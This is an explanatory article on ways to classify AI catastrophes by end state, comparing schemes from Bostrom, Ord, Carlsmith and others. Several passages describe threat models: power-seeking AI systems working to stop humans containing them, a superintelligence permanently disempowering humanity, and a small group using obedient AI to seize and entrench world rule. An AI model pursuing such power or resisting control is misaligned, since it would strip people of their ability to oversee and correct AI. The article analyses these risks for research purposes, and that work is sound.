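# Classifying AI catastrophes by end state: extinction, disempowerment, lock-in and suffering

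## What does it mean to classify an AI catastrophe by its end state?

An AI catastrophe is a disaster affecting whole societies, or all of humanity, in which artificial intelligence is the main cause or the main instrument. Researchers have imagined many, including an engineered plague, a coup, a system that escapes its developers' control, and a slow handover of every important decision to software. Comparing these catastrophes, or choosing which to work on, requires some way of sorting them. A pathway-first scheme sorts them by how they come about, using causes, actors or mechanisms as its top-level classes. An outcome-first scheme sorts them by end state, which is the lasting condition of the world afterwards, regardless of what brought it about.

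Four end states come up often. In extinction, no living humans remain. In disempowerment, humans survive but lose meaningful influence over the future, with no realistic way to regain it. In lock-in, some state of affairs, such as a set of values or a distribution of power, becomes permanent or nearly so. The fourth is severe suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. The risk of this is usually called s-risk.

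Two other terms, misalignment and superintelligence, come up in almost every discussion, but neither names an end state. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, leave everyone alive but powerless, or be switched off before it does much.

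### Pathway, severity, recoverability and end state

The end state of an AI catastrophe is the kind of world that is left afterward. The pathway is the chain of causes and events that leads there. Severity is how badly the catastrophe harms the people it reaches, regardless of how many it reaches, and recoverability is whether anyone could later undo the loss. These are separate matters, but when people are asked how bad a catastrophe would be, they often answer about one while thinking about another.

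A catastrophe's severity and its permanence vary nearly or entirely independently. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, but Europe recovered. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a more extreme case, in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all with lives of unrelieved torture. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things go back to normal. This catastrophe is about as severe as possible but has no lasting end state. A catastrophe could also conceivably be permanent but much less severe, if rulers whom nobody could ever remove governed tolerably.

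*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, describes risks by cause and by severity. Its severity scale combines how many people are affected, how bad the outcome is and whether recovery is possible. The scale runs from harm to individuals, through "catastrophic" risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, to "existential" risks, which allow none. It works well enough for setting priorities, since a mistake that nobody can learn from needs to be prevented. But its top level doesn't distinguish between extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that can't be removed.

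Classifying AI catastrophes by end state means distinguishing them by the condition in which they leave humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of the ways AI could bring down civilization, treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and explicitly rejects treating it as a single outcome or a linear scale of damage. It tracks biological survival, civilizational capacity and meaningful human agency. Extinction reduces all three to zero. An irreversible collapse leaves people alive without the capacity to rebuild, while permanent disempowerment could leave survival and capacity intact and remove only agency. Ranking these outcomes on a single scale would be hard without first deciding how much each of the three matters.

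### What makes a catastrophe existential

The standard definition of an existential catastrophe, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is the extinction of humanity or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for a good future. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so descendants who were no longer *Homo sapiens* would still count. The extinction also has to be premature, so a civilization that flourished for as long as physics allowed and then died with the universe would count as a success.

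Some definitions of "existential risk" are narrower. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, limits the term to outcomes that would result in human extinction. A permanent world dictatorship is therefore an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the Act's. Greaves prefers the broader usage because people who study these risks worry at least as much about some futures in which humans survive, such as a permanent drop to subsistence farming or an oppressive regime that never ends.

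The word "permanent" causes trouble, though. Suppose that "potential" means the best future still possible. Greaves then describes a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, but which has about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still open, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential and no existential catastrophe has occurred. That seems wrong. Greaves's repair is to work with expected value, the average of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

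$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,\big(E[V] - E_X[V]\big)$$

Here $E[V]$ is the expected value of the future beforehand, $E_C[V]$ is its expected value if $C$ happens, and $X$ is immediate, painless human extinction. The threshold $\alpha$ is a large fraction, and Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected value of the future was 100 units before the dictator took over, and that extinction and a dictatorship that never ends are both worth 0. If the takeover leaves a 1% chance of recovering the full 100 units, the future's expected value falls to 1 unit. The takeover then loses 99 units, compared with 100 for extinction, which is well above either threshold.

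(The supposing has to be causal. Otherwise, merely discovering that a dictatorship was permanent would count as a second catastrophe, because the news lowers expectations so sharply.)

The repair has a drawback, because the definition no longer requires permanence. The sadist could have enough victims to cross the threshold even though the world returns to normal. Greaves notes that restoring a permanence condition would exclude such cases, and Bostrom's definition already has one. Sorting by end state requires this condition, but the dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling suggests reading "permanent" as "very probably permanent".

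### The grid of scope and severity

Bostrom rates the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability, and plots the first two on a grid. Scope rises from personal through local and global to trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity rises from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Losing one hair is personal and imperceptible, thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and a genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks are pan-generational and crushing.

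One of Bostrom's examples is an "ephemeral global tyranny", which he classes as global in scope and crushing in severity. If the same tyranny never ended, it would count as existential. The permanent tyranny would kill no more people on its first day than the temporary one, and people living through that day might notice no difference.

To explain why that move matters so much, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only the last war also removes everyone who would have come later. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people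 at a time, there is room for at least $10^{16}$ lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people now alive. To simplify the argument, he assumes that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and that it does not depend on when the lives occur. Some ethical theories reject these assumptions.

Parfit's comparison concerned deaths, but Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, extends the reasoning to survivors, arguing that a repressive regime with permanent global control could prevent future lives worth living as effectively as annihilation. If so, the number of deaths is a poor guide to which catastrophes belong in the corner.

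Torres otherwise criticizes the grid, specifically an earlier version that Bostrom published with Milan Ćirković in 2008. Its scope axis starts by counting people across space and then switches to counting generations across time, so a survivable mutation that one person passes down indefinitely fits in no cell. Permanence also enters twice, through scope (all future generations) and through severity (a *permanent* reduction in quality of life). The 2013 grid has more levels but keeps the same kind of axis and the same wording about permanence, so both criticisms still seem to apply. Torres proposes giving time its own axis. These problems are a good reason to treat recoverability as a separate property instead of splitting it between scope and severity.

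### One seizure of power, sorted twice

Suppose that a few dozen people control the most capable AI systems in a powerful country. The systems do the work that a coup once needed willing soldiers and officials to do, and the group takes over the government. To take over the rest of the world, it needs what Bostrom has called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. Military superiority is the obvious way to get one. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes an economic route, in which the country that leads in AI might outgrow all the others combined without acting aggressively towards them or breaking any international norm. Once the group rules everywhere, it makes itself impossible to remove. Bostrom mentions ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation as techniques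 that might make this possible.

This plot counts as misuse when classified by cause. In Grey and Segerie's scheme, misuse covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, even if the AI works exactly as its designers intended. The label is useful because it places responsibility on particular humans and points to remedies, such as restricting who can command powerful systems and making sure that no small group can do so unwatched. Curing misalignment would not help here, since the conspirators want a perfectly obedient AI. But "misuse" also describes a malware attack that costs a bank a week's business and an engineered virus that kills everyone. The word doesn't indicate whether the plot succeeded or whether its effects would ever end.

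Classified by end state, the conspirators' seizure of power is lock-in, in the form of permanent rule by a few. From this, a reader can tell that people survive, that power no longer changes hands, and that plans for putting things right afterwards are probably worthless. The classification also groups the seizure with catastrophes that begin very differently but end the same way, such as an elected world government slowly making itself irremovable. However, it leaves out the conspirators and the moment when somebody might have stopped them. It also leaves out severity, since the regime could be murderous or just impossible to remove.

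The end-state label is also a forecast, whereas witnesses could in principle establish the cause at the time. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI has made permanent. Only its inner core knows this, and a resistance movement still hopes to overthrow it. People in that world would have strong evidence of misuse but no way to confirm the lock-in. If the regime did fall after twenty years, the pathway up to the takeover would be the same, but the end state would be different.

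### Three tests of a classification

Both labels for the seizure are correct, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer either scheme. Three tests can help. The first is exclusivity, meaning that no catastrophe fits more than one class. The second is coverage, meaning that every catastrophe fits at least one class. The third is usefulness, meaning that knowing a catastrophe's class helps someone decide what to do.

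Torres faults the grid on both coverage and exclusivity. It has no place for the inherited mutation, and its severity categories overlap, since an imperceptible harm is also an endurable one. Torres compares listing them as alternatives to calling a kitchen a "small house". Classifying by cause also produces overlap. Grey and Segerie count the concentration of power as a systemic risk, one that emerges from AI's place in society without anyone intending it, so the seizure could be classed as systemic as well as misuse. The case for calling it systemic is stronger if it happens by the economic route, because outgrowing one's neighbours is hardly misuse in the ordinary sense. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that their categories overlap, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit cleanly into any single category. The seizure is similarly hard to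 classify by end state. Almost everyone has permanently lost influence over the future, which sounds like disempowerment, but a few dozen humans have more influence over it than anyone in history.

A scheme can pass the first two tests and still be of little use. The classes "everyone is dead" and "someone is alive" exclude each other and cover every case, but the second includes both a permanent dictatorship and a mild recession. Grey and Segerie chose to classify by cause, even though causes overlap, because causes show where to intervene. How useful a scheme is also depends on who is using it. An engineer deciding which employees may give orders to a company's most powerful model needs to know about the pathways to catastrophe, while a government deciding whether a plan that guarantees human survival is good enough needs to know about end states.

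## How have the main schemes divided the possible bad futures?

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) seems to have introduced the term "existential risk", and it divided such catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bostrom replaced that scheme in 2013, and other researchers have proposed their own. All of these schemes sort futures mainly by what happens to the world, but they differ in what they treat as at stake. For one it is advanced technology, while another includes having a reason to get up in the morning. The same future can therefore count as extinction under one scheme and as a dystopia under another.

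### Posthumanity and technological maturity

The 2002 classes depend on whether humanity ever becomes a "posthuman" society, one of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than people have now.

- In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct relatively suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act of destruction.
- In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses its chance of becoming posthuman.
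- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have disappeared or nearly so.

In Bostrom's example of an AI bang, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. One of the shrieks closely resembles the seizure of power described earlier. In it, a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, and the posthuman world reflects only that group's values.

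To explain whimpers, Bostrom imagines a population of machine intelligences and uploads, which are human minds transferred to computers. They can reproduce almost instantly, so they could evolve far faster than biological humans do. Some spend part of their resources on "hobbies", which they enjoy but which produce nothing. Others put everything into productive work, and over time they outcompete the hobbyists. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would own a shrinking share of total wealth. Otherwise they would probably die out. Play presumably evolved in humans because it was useful, but the activities that are useful in the future may not be ones that people would now value, and may not even involve consciousness. The only way to prevent this outcome may be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organization, such as a democratic world government,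 which could tax the non-hobbyists.

This scheme has no clear place for a slow extinction. If the human population dwindled to nothing over several centuries without ever becoming posthuman, that would be too slow for a bang. It wouldn't be a whimper, which happens only after humanity becomes posthuman, or a crunch, in which human life continues. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of human fertility but leaves it off the list of bangs as too unlikely, without saying whether it would be too slow. The gap matters for AI, since a long handover of the economy to machines could conceivably end this way.

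Bostrom closed the gap in 2013 by removing speed from the definitions. He also replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", the point at which a civilization's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilization could presumably colonize space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. It need not have done any of this yet, as long as it could do so easily and quickly.

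A catastrophe's class depends first on whether humanity reaches technological maturity. If humanity dies out before then, the class is human extinction. If it survives but never reaches maturity, the class is permanent stagnation. If it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that only a small part of the possible value can be realized and nobody can feasibly fix this, the class is flawed realization. If it reaches maturity with good prospects but something later permanently ruins them, the class is subsequent ruination.

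Permanent stagnation has three subclasses. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present technology and never regains it. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above where it is now but far below maturity. Recurrent collapse is an extremely long cycle of collapse and rebuilding. It needs an unusual cause, one strong enough to bring down global civilization but too weak to kill everyone, which strikes again each time people rebuild, despite what they learned from the previous collapse. The longer the period considered, the more likely it is that civilization leaves the cycle, either by reaching maturity or through a lasting collapse and perhaps extinction. Bostrom notes that the same is true of plateaus.

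Flawed realization comes in two forms. In an unconsummated realization, humanity has mature technology but never puts it to good use. In an ephemeral realization, humanity uses it well at first, but the good state is bound to degenerate. For instance, humanity might reach maturity already split into factions that can never reunite, and then waste its resources on competition. People living through an ephemeral realization might not be able to tell it from subsequent ruination, since both involve a golden age followed by a permanent decline. They differ in whether the decline was already inevitable when the golden age began. Bostrom includes subsequent ruination for completeness, because people today can do nothing about it except help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

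The old classes mostly carry over to the new ones. Bangs become human extinction, crunches become permanent stagnation, and shrieks become flawed realizations. Whimpers, however, fall into more than one new class. The whimper in which competition eliminates everything valuable becomes an ephemeral realization. Conquest by hostile aliens, which Bostrom had counted as a whimper because it would take so long, becomes subsequent ruination.

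### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a simpler scheme that sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in. The outcome is extinction if no humans remain, unrecoverable collapse if humans survive without civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia if civilization survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value.

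Technological maturity is not a criterion in this scheme, so a permanent police state counts as a dystopia at any level of technology. A collapse counts only if it is global and irreversible, according to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

Ord splits dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and another EA Forum summary gives an example of each type. A dystopia is undesired if nobody wants it, as in a society imagined by the blogger Scott Alexander that has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but it survives because no one can safely be the first to stop. A dystopia is enforced if some people want it, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and desired if most people do. Convergence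 Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes two of Ord's examples of desired dystopias, a world that never recognizes some key form of harm or injustice and one that locks in a single fundamentalist religion.

"Dystopia" is a misleading word for some futures in this class. In another passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord argues that merely locking in humanity's current state would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but may have lost most of what life could have offered. An unrecoverable dystopia could therefore be a world no worse than today's in which progress has become impossible. Ord deliberately leaves the thresholds vague, requiring only that the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and very little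 remains. This vagueness may partly explain why researchers often leave the class out of their work. *Extinction of the human species*, a recent review, mentions "more esoteric dystopian scenarios" and then covers only extinction.

### Losing a reason to live

In *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy use three classes of scenario, based on what happens to people. In x-risk scenarios humans become extinct, in s-risk scenarios they suffer severely and continuously, and in i-risk scenarios they lose their *ikigai*, Japanese for a reason or purpose to live. The "x" stands for "existential", but here it covers only extinction, which is much narrower than Bostrom's use of the word.

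Ikigai includes the feeling that life is worth living and the activities that produce it, such as work, learning, teaching or caring for a pet. AI could take these away without physically harming anyone. If an AI system writes far better music than a composer, the composer may keep composing as a hobby, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect this to be frustrating. They suggest suicide rates, drug addiction and extreme social withdrawal as possible indicators of how many people are losing their ikigai.

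If these indicators work, researchers could measure ikigai loss today, and it comes in degrees. It can also be temporary, since a person who loses one purpose may find another. Ziesche and Yampolskiy spend most of their paper on ways to help people do this. AI systems would design virtual worlds for each person, where doctors could treat simulated patients and researchers could study the physics or history of invented universes. Loss of ikigai is an end state only if everyone, or nearly everyone, loses their purpose and can never find a new one.

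The three classes (extinction, severe suffering and loss of ikigai, or a sense of purpose) overlap and leave out some bad futures. Somebody in constant agony has probably lost any sense of purpose too. A permanent dictatorship whose subjects had fulfilling pursuits and decent health care would not fit any of the three.

### Trajectories

Yampolskiy also co-wrote *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which sorts the paths civilization could follow, across the entire time it could continue to exist, into four kinds. In a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly as it is now into the distant future. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events cause it significant harm. In a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. In an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth.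 Technological transformation and astronomical trajectories can be either very good or very bad.

Baum and colleagues accept that a future can belong to several classes, since a technological breakthrough might lead to catastrophe or to space colonies. They draw trajectories as curves over time but leave the vertical axis unlabelled, because population, wealth and quality of life could follow very different paths. Most of the curves probably fall to zero eventually. Stars will stop shining in about $10^{14}$ years, and proton decay may end matter in its current form in about $10^{36}$ years. On that timescale nearly all futures have the same end state, so the term "end state" is useful only for a condition that lasts a very long time rather than forever.

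Drawing the whole curve also shows how uncertain Ord's class of unrecoverable collapse is. Whether a collapse belongs there depends on what the survivors' descendants do, possibly thousands of years later. Baum and colleagues think agriculture would probably survive or return, because survivors would have better crops than early farmers did and libraries full of instructions. Industry is more doubtful. It has developed only once, in Britain, although China, Greece, India and Rome all had advanced agricultural civilizations. The cheapest fossil fuels are gone, though ruined cities would be a good source of metal. Baum and colleagues tentatively estimate that industry, once lost, is about as likely to return as not. If so, two wars that do equal damage could end up in different classes because industry later returns after only one of them.

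### Five futures in every scheme

The differences are easier to see with specific futures. Suppose that each of the following lasts for as long as civilization otherwise would have:

1. An AI system kills everyone.
2. AI systems run the world, and humans live comfortably but have no power.
3. A small group uses AI to set up a dictatorship that rules for ever.
4. Machines replace humans and run a rich, expanding economy, but none of them is conscious.
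5. Vast numbers of digital minds exist, and they suffer severely.

Bostrom and Ord discuss some of these cases themselves. The other placements in the table follow from the definitions.

| Future | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord | Ziesche and Yampolskiy | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction | X-risk | Catastrophe |
| Humans live comfortably without power | Shriek, crunch or no class | Flawed realization, plateauing or no class | Dystopia or no class | I-risk if people lose their purpose, otherwise no class | Technological transformation |
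| A dictatorship rules for ever | Crunch or shriek | Plateauing or flawed realization | Enforced dystopia | S-risk, i-risk or no class, depending on how people live | Technological transformation, and catastrophe if it does enough harm |
| A rich machine economy has no conscious beings | Whimper or shriek | Flawed realization (unconsummated if never put to good use) | Desired dystopia | X-risk | Technological transformation |
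| Vast numbers of digital minds suffer | Shriek | Flawed realization | Undesired or enforced dystopia | S-risk, if digital minds count | Technological transformation or astronomical, with negative value |

The schemes come closest to agreeing on how to classify a future in which AI kills everyone. Even this case is complicated, because Bostrom's broad sense of "humanity" might include the AI.

Bostrom's schemes can place a global dictatorship in either of two classes, depending on how it treats technology. A dictatorship that blocks progress is a crunch in the 2002 scheme and a plateau in the 2013 one, while one that allows progress but wastes the results is a shriek or a flawed realization, respectively. Two equally repressive regimes could therefore belong to different classes because one funds more research. Ord's scheme puts them together, which seems more useful to anyone trying to stop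 such a regime from forming. One reason to keep them apart is that, as Bostrom points out, a civilization that never reaches technological maturity might not survive once Earth becomes uninhabitable.

The schemes differ most in how they classify the unconscious machine economy. Bostrom uses a similar case to illustrate unconsummated realization, since the future might be very wealthy and capable yet, in the sense that matters, uninhabited. Under Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definitions it is extinction, because the humans are gone. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord lists it as a desired dystopia, describing worlds where people deliberately replace themselves with something less valuable, "such as machines incapable of feeling". However, his phrase "a world without humans" would seem to make it extinction too.

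The label "desired" fits this dystopia poorly, because the people who wanted it and built it are gone, and there may be nobody left who can desire anything. It fits even less well if nobody chose the outcome. The EA Forum summary also classes as a desired dystopia a world that hands more and more work to AI agents or digital copies of people until competition eliminates consciousness. The machines might insist that their lives were worth living. But if that counts as wanting the world they live in, the classification depends on statements that are in doubt, because the machines may not be conscious.

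This disagreement affects any estimate of the probability of extinction. One forecaster might count the unconscious economy as extinction and another might class it as a dystopia, so their estimates would differ even if they agreed about what would happen. The choice of what to measure has a similar effect. Baum and colleagues point out that extinction would normally reduce population, economic production and quality of life to zero, but automated technology might keep production going. Production might even boom, so someone measuring only production could miss the extinction.

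The suffering digital minds are hard to place for a different reason. Most of these schemes measure how much of a good future humanity loses, so they have no separate class for a future that is worse than nothing. Bostrom uses "shriek" even for a scenario in which a self-improving upload takes over and shapes the world to its own selfish preferences, though he says the result could be "worse than worthless". In 2013 he noted that some states might be much worse than death and suggested that one could add a "hellish" level of severity, but he didn't develop the idea. On Baum and colleagues' graphs, such futures do fall below zero. Ziesche and Yampolskiy have a class for suffering. Their definition mentions only humans, though they also argue that sentient virtual characters would deserve moral consideration.

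### Is disempowerment a class in any of them?

None of these schemes has a class for disempowerment, though several include it as an example or as a route to something else.

In 2002 Bostrom came close to identifying disempowerment in a footnote to his section on crunches. There he describes a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He doubts that this "could count as a whimper", though given where the footnote is, he probably meant a crunch. He writes that it would count only if the superintelligence were too limited to be a form of posthumanity itself. Otherwise, the outcome would be a shriek. The class therefore depends on what sort of being the AI is, not on how much influence humans have left.

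Bostrom's 2013 scheme has no category for the loss of human control as such. Suppose that conscious, superintelligent machines spread across the galaxy and live extremely good lives, while a few billion humans live comfortably on Earth with no say in anything. Machines can count as "humanity" for Bostrom, so humanity has reached technological maturity and, on many views of what is valuable, is using it well. On those views, this outcome is not an existential catastrophe. If the machines wasted their resources, the outcome would count as a flawed realization, but because of the waste rather than the humans' loss of control.

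Ord, too, treats AI taking control as central to the danger, but as a route to bad outcomes rather than a class of outcome. An extract from his book, Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), contrasts humanity, which can choose its own future, with chimpanzees and blackbirds, which can't, then describes how an AI system might take that control away. Ord uses the word "disempowerment" once in the extract, to describe "With Folded Hands", a science fiction story by Jack Williamson in which robots protect people so thoroughly that they leave them nothing to do. He mentions it alongside Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an attempt at utopia gone wrong, and describes both as "sort of best-case scenarios" for a misaligned AI. In his three-way scheme, these worlds would be dystopias if they lost most of humanity's potential.

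Baum and colleagues also treat control by autonomous technologies as a possible cause of a trajectory with negative value. The loss of ikigai, or a sense of purpose, differs from disempowerment because people can have purpose without power. In the virtual worlds that Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose as a remedy, AI systems choose activities to suit each person, adjust them to increase the person's satisfaction and praise the person for taking part. The inhabitants might have plenty to live for but no influence over anything outside those worlds.

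Whether the missing class is a defect depends on why losing power is bad. If losing it matters only when people end up dead, miserable or far short of what they could have had, the older schemes already cover every case that matters. But people who have permanently lost power also can't correct a mistake discovered later, even if they are comfortable at first. A scheme based only on how good the world is would not capture this, at least until something went wrong.

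## What separates human extinction from permanent disempowerment?

Unlike the older schemes, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, has a separate class for outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose meaningful influence over the future. Its other two classes are extinction and irreversible civilizational collapse.

For the Sienickis, people have meaningful influence when they can in practice, through suitable institutions, shape the important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. This doesn't require supervising every decision or understanding every machine. Suppose software sets every train timetable in a country. People there still have influence over their railways if parliament can replace the software, but they have lost much of it if parliament keeps only the legal right to do so and nobody remembers how to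 run trains without the software.

The end states can overlap, and avoiding one doesn't guarantee avoiding another. For instance, people might rebuild everything they lost in a global collapse but still be permanently disempowered, because AI systems never hand back control.

### Why extinction needs an argument of its own

Wrecking civilization is much easier than killing everyone, because people live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Some would probably adapt to losing it. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. Even a population that could no longer have children would not be extinct yet, and its prospects would depend on what medical technology it still had.

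The Sienickis conclude that even strong evidence of severe disruption is not enough to predict extinction. They break a disaster into five steps: an AI-related process has serious effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and survival or recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. If an AI system crashed a national power grid, that would be evidence for the first step or two, but we would learn very little from it about the last.

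Suppose someone uses AI to design a virus that kills 95% of the people it infects. The other 5% would survive, along with everyone the virus never reached, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what kills them. One possible answer is that an AI system is still active and working against the survivors. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas power-seeking AI agents would actively work to stop humans from containing them. This explanation also needs evidence about what such a system could do and why it would bother to pursue small, scattered groups of people.

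Human extinction requires even the last survivors to die, and it is permanent because nobody is left to recover. Disempowerment leaves people alive who might regain control, so anyone who predicts that it will be permanent has to explain why they never would. Evidence about one outcome is therefore often of little use for the other. For example, whether a virus could reach every island has almost no bearing on whether a parliament could take back powers it has delegated to software.

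A single scale of damage can hide this difference. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, sort losses of control over AI into three grades in *The Loss of Control Playbook*:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, but possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
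- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

The grades combine severity, which here includes the number of people affected, with persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. Persistence is different from recoverability, because a harm that stops quickly may still have destroyed something that nobody can restore.

Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their analysis because it is so uncertain. It would also be hard to classify as bounded or strict. If people were comfortable but could never regain control, the loss would be too persistent to count as bounded. It would count as strict only if losing all say over the future is in itself a maximally severe harm.

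### Counting each future once

The probabilities of extinction and permanent loss of agency can't simply be added, because the two endpoints overlap. The Sienickis define permanent loss of agency broadly enough to include extinction, since people who no longer exist have no influence. "Disempowerment", in the sense of people surviving without power, is the rest of this larger class.

To take some invented figures, suppose that there is an 8% chance that humanity permanently loses its agency, and that this includes a 3% chance of extinction. The chance that people survive but are disempowered is then 5%. If $A$ is the loss of agency and $X$ is extinction, the chance of at least one of them is

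$$P(A \cup X) = P(A) + P(X) - P(A \cap X) = 8\% + 3\% - 3\% = 8\%$$

Adding 8% and 3% would give 11%, which counts every extinction twice.

The paper also warns against multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint, for the same reason. In this example, humanity has a 92% chance of keeping its agency and a 97% chance of avoiding extinction. Humanity avoids extinction in every future where it keeps its agency, so the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 92% and the total risk is 8%. Multiplying the two chances gives 89.2%, which overstates the total risk as 10.8%. Multiplication works only if the outcomes are independent, and these outcomes overlap and share causes.

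A 2% chance of irreversible collapse would raise the total to 9% if half of these collapses ended in extinction and, in the other half, the survivors still ran what was left of their society. Only the second half adds to the total, because extinction is already counted. Adding the three headline figures would give 13%.

Two forecasters who both see a 3% chance of extinction and a 5% chance that humanity survives but is permanently disempowered might report different risks of disempowerment. The one who counts extinction as disempowerment would report 8%, and the other would report 5%. Some expert surveys avoid double counting by asking for a single probability that covers both outcomes, but the answers don't show how much of that probability is extinction.

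### Is losing power a catastrophe in itself?

Carlsmith sets out an argument for existential catastrophe without mentioning anyone dying. Its six premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each is conditional on the earlier ones being true. The percentages are the probabilities he gave them in 2021.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people (65%).
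2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
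6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the first five premises gives a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. The last premise is about how bad that outcome would be rather than what will happen, and including it lowers the figure to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. (In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) Someone who gave the last premise only a 50% chance would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 2.7%, but would still put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 5.4%.

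Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about this premise very much, and he raises several doubts about it. He loosely follows Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, so disempowering humans counts as one only if the AI systems would make much worse use of the future than humans would have. He is unconvinced by the view that all sufficiently intelligent minds would end up with similar goals, perhaps because those goals are objectively right. He gives the example of an AI system programmed to lose at chess, which wouldn't conclude that it ought to win if it were made more intelligent.

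He finds other grounds for optimism harder to assess. Intelligent agents might have strategic reasons to cooperate, though he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this once AI systems were much more powerful than humans. The systems might be conscious, enjoy their lives or share some of our values. If so, the future might keep much of its value even though humans no longer controlled it.

Carlsmith also does not think that humans have a deep right to rule over AI. He thinks sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may turn out to be right. But he does not want this forced on humanity before people understand what is at stake, so his last premise covers only *unintentional* disempowerment.

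However, the word "unintentional" describes a pathway. Two worlds could be identical a thousand years from now, with the same contented machines and the same comfortable, powerless humans, even if people in one handed over power after long deliberation and people in the other lost control by accident. Only the accidental loss falls under Carlsmith's premise. One defence is that a deliberate choice is evidence about the end state, because people who had thought carefully would probably have chosen a better future. But anyone who thinks consent matters for its own sake has to classify these two worlds partly by how they came about.

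Whether an outcome counts as disempowerment can also depend on who ends up with the power. Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that nobody controls, and he sets aside cases where AI gives power to the wrong people. His argument therefore wouldn't cover a few dozen conspirators using obedient AI to take over the world, even though almost everyone else would permanently lose influence. The Sienickis leave open how influence must be spread among people before humanity as a whole has it.

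### Losing influence without a disaster

The AI systems in Carlsmith's argument seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no system tried to take it. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because human labour and thought keep those institutions running. A government that depends on its workers' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep those workers healthy and reasonably content. If AI did nearly all the work, that reason would weaken, and votes might not be enough to replace it.

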